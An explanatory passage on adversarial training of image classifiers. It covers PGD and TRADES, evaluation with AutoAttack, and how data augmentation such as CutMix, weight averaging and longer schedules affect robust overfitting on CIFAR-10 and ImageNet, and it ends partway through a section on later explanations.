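# Data augmentation, pre-training and longer schedules in the adversarial training of image classifiers

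## What adversarial training, data augmentation and pre-training are

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each picture within a fixed limit to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered picture. An ordinary classifier may label new photographs very accurately, but an attacker who has its weights can make it misclassify almost any of them by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training reduces this weakness, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

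Researchers have tried to improve this trade-off with three techniques from ordinary training: stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), pre-training (starting from weights produced by earlier training) and longer schedules. Their results differ on how much each one helps and, for augmentation, on whether it helps at all. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, car and boat. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and networks normally receive them at 224×224 pixels.

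### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's output for an image x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case in place of the plain loss:

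min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

δ is the perturbation, with one number for each pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies solving them in turn. Each training step finds the worst δ, then holds it fixed and adjusts the weights as if x + δ were an ordinary training image. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their loss is not differentiable everywhere and nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

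To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Run the network forwards on x + δ to get the loss, then backwards to get its gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters, not its size.
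4. Project: pull back any pixel value that has left the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and train on the final image.

In symbols, each update is δ ← proj[ δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) ]. (The procedure climbs the loss; the name refers to descent on the negative of the loss.) On CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 8 and α = 2 and took seven steps. One update of three pixel values, with invented numbers, might look like this:

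| Original value | δ before | Gradient | δ after the step | δ after projection | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +7 | +0.4 | +9 | +8 | 108 |
| 200 | −3 | −0.001 | −5 | −5 | 195 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.2 | −4 | −3 | 0 |

The first value exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to +8. The second moves a full step although its gradient is tiny. The third stays within the budget but would end at −1, which is not a valid pixel value, so it stops at 0.

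An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. It needs little compute, but training against it fails when ε is large, because the network overfits to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. Training against an attack that takes several small steps works much better, and using still more compute on the attack during training seems to help little. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, the runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. Network size mattered more, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

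Many later studies use a variant called TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, which favours accuracy, plus a penalty on the difference between the network's class probabilities for the altered and unaltered images. The penalty pushes the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) away from the data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the penalty as β · KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x)), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the weight of robustness against accuracy. The attack that produces the altered image maximises this divergence, so it needs no label.

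### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the attack's budget, which is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are fractions because software rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1.

Robust accuracy also means little unless the attack is specified. An attack that finds a perturbation that changes the label shows that the network is vulnerable at that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

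Those differences are mild because the network really was robust to a degree. Other defences mainly spoiled the gradient that the attack follows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect, which a suitably adapted attack can get round. Even a defence that does make a network more robust can spoil the gradient by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero when a network gives the correct class a probability close to one. Computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, can make the attack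 work again.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a form of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, where ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout.
- APGD on a loss that compares the score of the correct class with that of a chosen wrong class and divides by the spread among the top scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
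- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and makes up to 5,000 random trials.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters, since one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell three points to 44.04%. The single ImageNet model tested at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 27.6% and a clean accuracy of 63.4%.

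RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used benchmark, and finds that the newest robust models have come closer to ordinary models in clean accuracy but are still less accurate. Comparisons across studies are safest when both studies used AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget. Robust accuracy measured with plain PGD is usually a few percentage points too high.

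### The augmentations

Data augmentation gives the network a slightly different version of each training image on every pass through the training data. The mildest kind shifts the image. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes the standard recipe for CIFAR-10, which adds a border of four black pixels on every side, making the image 40×40, and then cuts out a 32×32 window at random. This method, called pad-and-crop, allows 81 positions. Many studies also mirror the image left to right half of the time. On ImageNet the usual counterpart is a random crop of varying size and shape, also with mirroring.

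DeVries and Taylor's Cutout blanks out a square of fixed size, 16×16 pixels for CIFAR-10. The square's centre can be anywhere in the image, so part of the square often lies outside it. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good results, probably because it leaves some images nearly whole. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) proposes a similar method, Random Erasing, which leaves the image unchanged with probability 0.5. Otherwise, it draws a rectangle covering 2% to 40% of the image's area, redraws until the rectangle fits inside the image, and fills it with random pixel values. *Survey: Image Mixing and Deleting for Data Augmentation* (2021) notes that the two methods differ mainly in how they choose the region.

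Two further methods combine pairs of training images and change the label as well. MixUp, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, takes a weighted average of two images and of their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, a dog image and a cat image become a double exposure with the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 cat". The weight λ is drawn at random from the distribution Beta(α, α), where α controls how strong the mixing tends to be. (The step size of PGD is also written α but is unrelated.) As α approaches zero, λ is almost always near 0 or 1, so the images are barely mixed. At α = 1 every weight is equally likely, and above 1 near-equal blends become common. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got gains for α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the network underfit.

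CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle from one image into another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B,  ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

The mask M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The rectangle's sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so it covers a share 1 − λ of the area, and the label weights each class by the share of the area its image covers. For λ = 0.75 on a 32×32 image, the patch is 16×16 and the label gives a quarter of its weight to the patch's class. Every pixel still comes from a real photograph, whereas Cutout blanks out pixels and MixUp blends two whole images together.

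RandAugment (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) draws N operations at random from a list of 14, all equally likely, and applies them one after the other. The list includes rotation, shearing, shifting, changes of contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness, and one that leaves the image unchanged. A single magnitude M sets the strength of all the operations, so the user has two numbers to choose, N and M. With N = 2, there are 14² = 196 possible sequences.

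Each of these methods helps ordinary training. In their inventors' experiments on CIFAR-10, they reduced test error from 3.8–3.9% to between 2.7% and 3.1%. Cubuk and colleagues found that larger networks and larger training sets needed stronger augmentation. With MixUp, one ImageNet network did 0.2 points better than the same network without it after 90 epochs (passes through the training set), and 1.5 points better after 200. An augmentation tested on a small model with a short schedule can therefore look worse than it is, and nothing suggests that adversarial training is an exception.

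Studies of adversarial training often use the terms "basic" and "heavy" augmentation. Basic augmentation means random cropping, sometimes with mirroring and small colour changes, while heavy augmentation means several strong methods used together. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), the basic set is random cropping alone, and the heavy set is RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and Random Erasing.

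### Where augmentation meets the attack

When adversarial training uses data augmentation, each training step draws a batch of images, augments them at random, attacks the augmented images and then updates the weights. In the min-max objective, x is the augmented image, and with MixUp or CutMix y is the mixed label. The perturbation budget ε is therefore measured from the augmented image. A crop may shift every pixel, and a colour change may alter them all by far more than 8/255, but the attacker can still use the full ε. Attacking before augmenting would remove much of the perturbation, because averaging an attacked image equally with a clean one would halve it and Cutout would delete part of it.

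Augmentation, like adversarial training, exposes a network to altered pictures, but on its own it can make a network look robust merely because the attack used to test it is weak. Yun and colleagues used the one-step FGSM to attack ImageNet classifiers that had never had adversarial training. They measured an accuracy of 8.2% for the plain network, 11.5% with Cutout, 24.4% with MixUp and 31.0% with CutMix, but tried no stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues tested MixUp on ImageNet against both FGSM and a ten-step attack with the same budget. MixUp cut the error from 90.7% to 75.2% under FGSM, but only from 99.9% to 99.6% under the ten-step attack.

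The reason is largely geometric. An augmentation alters the image in a direction that has nothing to do with the network's weak points, while an attack heads straight for the decision boundary, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one that matters. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, made this precise for linear classifiers. They added random noise of length r to the training points and asked what margin, or distance between the original points and the boundary, the added points guarantee. With probability at least 1 − p, the guaranteed margin is no larger than

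r · √( (2 ln n + 2 ln(1/p)) / d )

where n is the number of added points and d the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. For a million added points and p = 0.01, the bound comes to about 0.11r, so the noise protects against perturbations roughly a ninth of its own length. To bring the margin close to r, n must grow exponentially with d.

The result has limits, because Rajput and colleagues also proved that much larger noise, carefully scaled, can secure a good margin with a manageable number of points. It applies to image augmentation in deep networks only by analogy, since crops and colour shifts are not random noise and deep networks are not linear. Still, it fits the measurements and explains why adversarial training is so much more efficient, since adversarial training looks for the most harmful direction for each image. Any contribution augmentation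 makes to robustness comes from changing how well adversarial training generalises. One reason to expect a benefit is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while it keeps rising on training images. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights at test time.

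### The networks

The experiments use four families of network. ResNets are stacks of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses a wider version, the Wide ResNet, with 36 million to 267 million weights. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into non-overlapping patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and use attention to let every patch exchange information with every other. Swin Transformers restrict attention to small windows, shift the windows from layer to layer, and merge patches so that the image shrinks in stages, as in a ResNet. ConvNeXt is a ResNet modernised with ideas from Swin. It uses convolutions throughout but, like the transformers, begins by cutting the image into patches. Some of the studies replace this step with a ConvStem, a short series of small overlapping convolutions.

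### Two kinds of pre-training

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Pre-training replaces them with weights from an earlier round of training, which in this field can be one of two quite different kinds.

In clean pre-training, the first round is ordinary training, without any attack. Singh and colleagues, for example, took publicly available classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet and then trained them adversarially on the same images. The second round uses no new data, so any gain must come from the better starting point. The starting weights already hold useful visual features but have almost no robustness. The ordinary ImageNet network in the MixUp experiment classified only 0.1% of images correctly under the ten-step attack.

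In adversarial pre-training, the network first undergoes adversarial training on a large dataset, which gives it some robustness. A second, usually shorter round of adversarial training (fine-tuning) then adapts it to the smaller dataset of interest. "Pre-trained" in a study's description may refer to standard or adversarial pre-training, which require very different amounts of computation.

### Counting the cost

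The number of passes per image, epochs × (attack steps + 1), is a rough measure of how much computation training takes. One pass is a run forwards and backwards through the network. Each attack step takes one pass, and updating the weights takes one more. Fifty epochs with a two-step attack take 50 × 3 = 150 passes per image, and 300 epochs with a three-step attack take 300 × 4 = 1,200. Ordinary training has no attack steps, so 300 epochs of clean pre-training take only 300 passes. People who download pre-trained weights don't run these passes themselves, so it is easy to forget to count them when comparing a pre-trained model with one trained from scratch.

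The measure doesn't account for the size of the network, the images or the dataset, and it slightly undercounts the passes in TRADES, which also has to run the unaltered image. It works best for comparing schedules on the same data. Rebuffi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with a ten-step attack, or 4,400 passes per image, while a short ImageNet run uses 150. Over the whole dataset, the totals are similar, at about 220 million image passes for CIFAR-10 and 195 million for ImageNet, but each ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels. Long schedules and many attack steps are therefore practical on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

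## CutMix and weight averaging on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is small enough for long adversarial training, but longer training can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented this problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and tested Cutout and MixUp as remedies. Neither beat simply stopping early, and for about a year the published evidence suggested that stronger augmentation did not improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues obtained large gains by combining augmentation with weight averaging.

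### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 (WRN-28-10) for 200 epochs with random cropping, against a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

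Ordinary training rarely behaves this way. Networks can usually fit their training images perfectly without losing test accuracy, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can afford. In adversarial training, Rice and colleagues, who gave robust overfitting its name, found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
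| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has images like those of CIFAR-10 in 100 classes. The ImageNet result is the least reliable of the four. Rice and colleagues continued the training of a published ResNet-50 whose earlier schedule they could not establish. Its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. Some of the ImageNet drop may therefore be due to instability.

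Because the decline on CIFAR-10 began just after a drop in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, one of which lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs. The curves became smoother, but robust accuracy still peaked and fell, and every peak was lower than with the abrupt drop. Stretching one of these schedules from 200 to 300 epochs lowered both the peak and the final robust accuracy. Larger networks helped. Doubling the width of the WRN-28-10 raised the peak from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final value from 48.6% to 51.2%, but robust accuracy still fell after its peak.

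Early stopping avoids the decline by keeping the weights from the best epoch. A small validation set is enough to choose that epoch without using the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and measured robust accuracy on them during training. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18, the epoch chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the epoch that was best on the test set itself.

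The published result for TRADES, 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, came from an early epoch. Plain adversarial training of the same architecture reached 57.7% under that attack when it was also stopped at its best epoch. Much of the apparent improvement from new algorithms had therefore come from choosing a better epoch, and any new technique now had to beat plain adversarial training with early stopping.

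### Cutout and MixUp against early stopping

Rice and colleagues next tested whether augmentation could prevent robust overfitting. They trained the ResNet-18 with Cutout, using squares from 2 to 20 pixels wide, and with MixUp, using α from 0.2 to 2.0. The table gives the setting with the best final result for each method, and a run with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

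| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy at the best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
| Cutout, 14 pixels | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% |
| MixUp, α = 1.4 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 82.8% |

The "final" result is an average over the last five epochs, except for early stopping, where it comes from the epoch chosen using the validation images.

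When training ran for the full schedule, neither Cutout nor MixUp matched early stopping. With weak settings the network still overfitted, and with strong ones the task became so hard that it underfitted. When Rice and colleagues also stopped the augmented runs early, Cutout matched early stopping alone, and MixUp beat it by 0.4 points, too small a difference to matter. Only the extra images clearly improved peak performance.

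Robust test accuracy in the MixUp runs was noisy but tended to improve throughout training instead of peaking and then falling. MixUp had largely stopped the overfitting, but its best epoch was no better, so a comparison of best epochs did not show this benefit.

### Augmentation and averaging, tested apart

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust models, changing one factor at a time. Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 trained for 200 epochs with pad-and-crop, mirroring and early stopping. They measured robust accuracy with a combination of the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn. The baseline averaged 50.80% over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

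None of the ready-made augmentation policies improved on it. AutoAugment, which a search algorithm found for ordinary training, gave 50.37% robust accuracy, AugMix gave 50.12%, and RandAugment gave only 47.37%. Random colour changes at the highest strength lowered robust accuracy to 49.51%, but converting a fifth of the images to grey, with no other colour change, gave 51.49%. Gowal and colleagues used the policies' default settings, which were designed mainly for ImageNet, and noted that further tuning might help. They did not run Cutout or MixUp, citing the results of Rice and colleagues instead.

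Longer training did not help either. Increasing the schedule from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 50.16%, even with early stopping. More varied data allowed a longer schedule. With 500,000 extra images, the best length was 400 epochs, and training for 800 epochs reduced robust accuracy from 58.41% to 56.98%.

Weight averaging was more successful. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the trainer keeps a second set θ′ and adjusts it after every step:

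θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Each step multiplies the influence of all earlier weights by the decay rate τ, which is slightly below 1, so θ′ is an average of the weights over roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) steps. θ′ replaces θ only at test time. With τ = 0.9975, the window is about 400 steps, or roughly one epoch in this setup, and robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 52.31%. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less.

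Gowal and colleagues then combined the choices that had worked: TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a much larger network, the WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights. The resulting model reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record for CIFAR-10 without extra images. They still used pad-and-crop augmentation. Because they had varied one choice at a time, they never tested stronger augmentation together with weight averaging.

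### Putting the two together

Rebuffi and colleagues found that adding 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 eliminated robust overfitting, and that weight averaging still raised robust accuracy. With CIFAR-10 alone, averaging helped at first, but the averaged network's robust accuracy later fell too, because the moving average gradually included more overfitted weights. They therefore proposed that averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady from one step to the next. If so, an augmentation that prevents robust overfitting could be valuable even if no single epoch produces an especially good network.

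They tested this with a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES for 400 epochs in batches of 512 images. The learning rate dropped tenfold two-thirds of the way through, and the weight averaging used a decay rate of 0.999. For each setting, including the baseline, they trained two networks, stopped each early using 1,024 held-out images, and reported the one that did better on those images. They tested with the same mix of attacks as Gowal and colleagues, and for their main CIFAR-10 models the results agreed with full AutoAttack to within about 0.1 points.

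| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 points |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 points |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.50% | 5.0 points |

Without weight averaging, CutMix gave robust accuracy about one point lower than pad-and-crop, so researchers making a comparison in the style of Rice and colleagues would have rejected it. With averaging, it was three points better. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.3% to about 86%.

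The training curves fit the hypothesis. With pad-and-crop, robust accuracy began to fall as soon as the learning rate dropped, and the averaged network's accuracy also fell, but more slowly. With MixUp, the ordinary weights peaked clearly lower but did not decline, and the averaged weights kept improving until they overtook pad-and-crop. CutMix peaked close to pad-and-crop and did not overfit, and its averaged weights ended with the highest robust accuracy. Cutout reached a similar peak but overfit, and it gained less from averaging.

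The row without augmentation is harder to explain. A network that sees the same images in every epoch should overfit most, yet averaging added 7.5 points, more than it added with CutMix. The hypothesis of Rebuffi and colleagues doesn't predict this. The reason may be timing, since such a network probably reaches its best epoch early, while the learning rate is still high and the weights fluctuate from step to step. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging brings robust accuracy to about 50% very early in training. In that phase averaging smooths out noise, much as a drop in the learning rate would, and this benefit does not depend on avoiding overfitting later.

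With averaging, the ready-made policies also improved on pad-and-crop by about a point each: AutoAugment reached 55.68% and RandAugment 55.46%. Gowal and colleagues had seen RandAugment lose more than three points. But besides averaging weights, Rebuffi and colleagues tuned the number and strength of RandAugment's operations, changed the loss and doubled the number of epochs, so the comparison does not show how much of the reversal was due to averaging. They also did not compare schedule lengths, so the contribution of the 400 epochs is unknown.

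### Other networks and datasets

CutMix raised robust accuracy on every architecture Rebuffi and colleagues tried, but its effect on clean accuracy depended on the architecture. All the figures below are for models that use weight averaging.

| Network | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
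| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% robust accuracy, almost three points above the previous record. On the ResNet-18, CutMix gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, which many users would consider a poor trade-off. This is probably because a small network has limited capacity for adversarial training, and CutMix makes the task harder. Rice and colleagues had tested augmentation on a ResNet-18, which also made them less likely to find a large gain.

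The method also worked against attacks constrained by the overall length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value. CutMix raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy against these attacks from 72.56% to 76.12%.

On other datasets the gains were smaller. With the same network, robust accuracy rose from 28.75% to 30.50% on CIFAR-100, from 21.83% to 23.83% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and only from 56.83% to 57.32% on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected the small gain on SVHN, because its pictures often show several digits but only one is labelled. A rectangle from another picture may add a stray digit or cover the labelled one, while the mixed label depends only on the rectangle's area. They did not test this explanation, but CutMix does rely on a patch's area roughly reflecting how much information the patch contains about the class.

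Augmentation remained a weak substitute for new images. The WRN-70-16 of Gowal and colleagues had reached 65.88% robust accuracy with 500,000 extra images and pad-and-crop, compared with 60.07% for CutMix without extra images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) proposed a reason in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work. They took 10,000 images from each of MixUp, Cutout and CutMix and used a measure of visual similarity to find each image's nearest neighbour among the original CIFAR-10 images. Ideally, the neighbour would be as likely to come from the test set as from the training set. For the extra images it came from both, but for all three augmentations it usually came from the training set. Augmented images stay close to their sources, so they fill few of the gaps between training images. Images from generative models fill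 more of these gaps and raised robust accuracy further.

Adding CutMix to the extra images lowered the WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised the WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that the smaller network could not fit so much varied data, which is consistent with the ResNet-18 result.

### Averaged weights as an ensemble

Why should steady robust accuracy make averaging more useful? Rebuffi and colleagues answered in terms of ensembles, that is, several networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble improves on its members if they are about equally good but make different mistakes. Running many networks is expensive, but averaging their weights can approximate it. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the weights at successive steps, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their shares in the average, then

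f(x; w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …) ≈ w₁f(x; θ₁) + w₂f(x; θ₂) + …

where f(x; θ) stands for the network's output scores. The left side is one network with averaged weights and the right side is an ensemble. The two are equal if the scores change linearly with the weights over the range in question. Rebuffi and colleagues justified this by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. This is the loosest step in the argument, since the best-known evidence concerns linearity in the pixels and the formula needs linearity in the weights.

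Rebuffi and colleagues could test the other steps directly. They took three snapshots from a single CutMix run, without averaging, and recorded which of the 10,000 test images each one classified correctly under attack. The totals were nearly the same, but on average each snapshot made 888 errors that neither of the other two made. A majority vote would help on such images even against a new attack, because the attacker cannot change the majority if two of the three snapshots resist every permitted perturbation of the image. The net gain would be smaller than 888 images, because the vote also loses images that only one snapshot classifies correctly. They gave no matching count for pad-and-crop, so it is unclear whether CutMix snapshots differ from one another more than pad-and-crop snapshots do.

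CutMix networks seem to complement one another better than pad-and-crop networks do. An ensemble of two independently trained CutMix networks reached 56.35%, 3.8 points more than one of them alone. An ensemble of two independently trained pad-and-crop networks reached 55.69%, 1.3 points more than the 54.44% that Rebuffi and colleagues gave for a single network. This comparison may not be quite fair, because 54.44% is also their figure for a network with weight averaging, while the single CutMix network had none. Measured against the 53.66% of an unaveraged pad-and-crop network, the gain is 2.0 points, still well below that of CutMix. Averaging the weights of a single CutMix run gave 57.50%, more than the ensemble of two runs, and adds almost no computation to training.

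If averaging works by combining good and varied snapshots, a longer window should help as long as all the snapshots in it are good. Rebuffi and colleagues varied the decay rate τ, which sets the length of the window. Robust accuracy rose with every increase in τ they tried when they used CutMix, but peaked at τ = 0.9925 and then fell when they used pad-and-crop. An epoch in their setup has a little under 100 steps, so τ = 0.9925 averages over about 130 steps, or one and a half epochs, while τ = 0.999 averages over about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs. With pad-and-crop, ten epochs after the drop in the learning rate are enough for overfitted weights to make the averaged model less robust.

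This result also suggests that the main comparison may favor CutMix, because the standard setting of 0.999 suited it better than the baseline. The effect is probably small, since Gowal and colleagues had obtained 57.14% robust accuracy for the WRN-70-16 with a shorter averaging window, close to the 57.17% that the pad-and-crop baseline of Rebuffi and colleagues reached under the same attacks.

### Patches and blends

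MixUp prevented overfitting, but the weight-averaged network trained with it was only about one point better than pad-and-crop. Methods that cut or paste rectangles did better. They included Cutout, CutMix, SmoothMix (a relative of CutMix) and RICAP, which assembles a picture from four others.

MixUp worked best at α = 0.2, the mildest blending, and robust accuracy fell steadily as α increased. At α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the blends take at least 90% of their weight from one image, so most look almost like ordinary photographs. Rice and colleagues had found α = 1.4 best, but they were judging the last epochs of a run without weight averaging, where strong blending was the only protection against overfitting. With averaging and early stopping, the damage strong blending does to the images outweighed that protection.

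Cutout and CutMix showed the opposite pattern. Both worked best with large squares, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, or up to 39% of the area. The amount an augmentation changes an image therefore doesn't determine whether it helps. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that adversarial training depends on low-level features, such as edges and textures, and that an augmentation should leave these intact. CutMix removes part of a picture but leaves the rest unchanged, whereas MixUp alters every pixel. This may matter more under attack than in ordinary training. Blending two images equally halves the contrast of every edge, but the attacker can still change each pixel value by 8/255, which is enough to erase some edges that would have survived in the original picture.

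To test the idea, they trained a WRN-28-10 with one RandAugment operation at a time and compared each result with the median over all the operations, which was about 54%. Most operations stayed within a point of it. Three did not:

| Operation | What it does | Effect at strength 3 | Effect at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | Turns the picture into its negative | −6.8 points | −5.2 points |
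| Posterize | Reduces the number of brightness levels | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
| Solarize | Inverts only the brighter pixels | −2.2 points | +0.5 points |

They measured these effects on the validation images, where each image counts for 0.1 points and differences of a point or two can be due to chance. The losses from Invert and strong Posterize are clearly real, but the loss from Solarize may not be. The Posterize result supports the hypothesis, since Posterize destroys fine gradations and creates false edges. The Invert result is less convincing evidence, because a negative keeps every edge in place and reverses light, dark and colour. Invert may do harm simply because the test set contains no negatives.

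Dropping the three operations improved RandAugment from 55.46% to 56.51%. Combined with CutMix, it reached 58.09%, 0.6 points more than CutMix alone. This gain is modest and came from a search over twelve settings. Later work designed augmentation policies specifically for adversarial training.

### Later accounts of robust overfitting

Rebuffi and colleagues showed that preventing robust overfitting makes weight averaging more effective, but they did not show what causes the overfitting or why CutMix prevents it when Cutout does not. Two later studies suggest explanations in which the labels are important.

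Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the decline to the loss of features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from birds and frogs, but they also raise the "truck" score when the picture shows a car. If the label is only "car", the loss penalises that score. Early in training, the benefit outweighs the penalty. Later, when the training loss is already low, the network can lower it further by relying on features that only one class has, such as the shape of a car's roof. It then has fewer other features to use when an attacker disturbs those.

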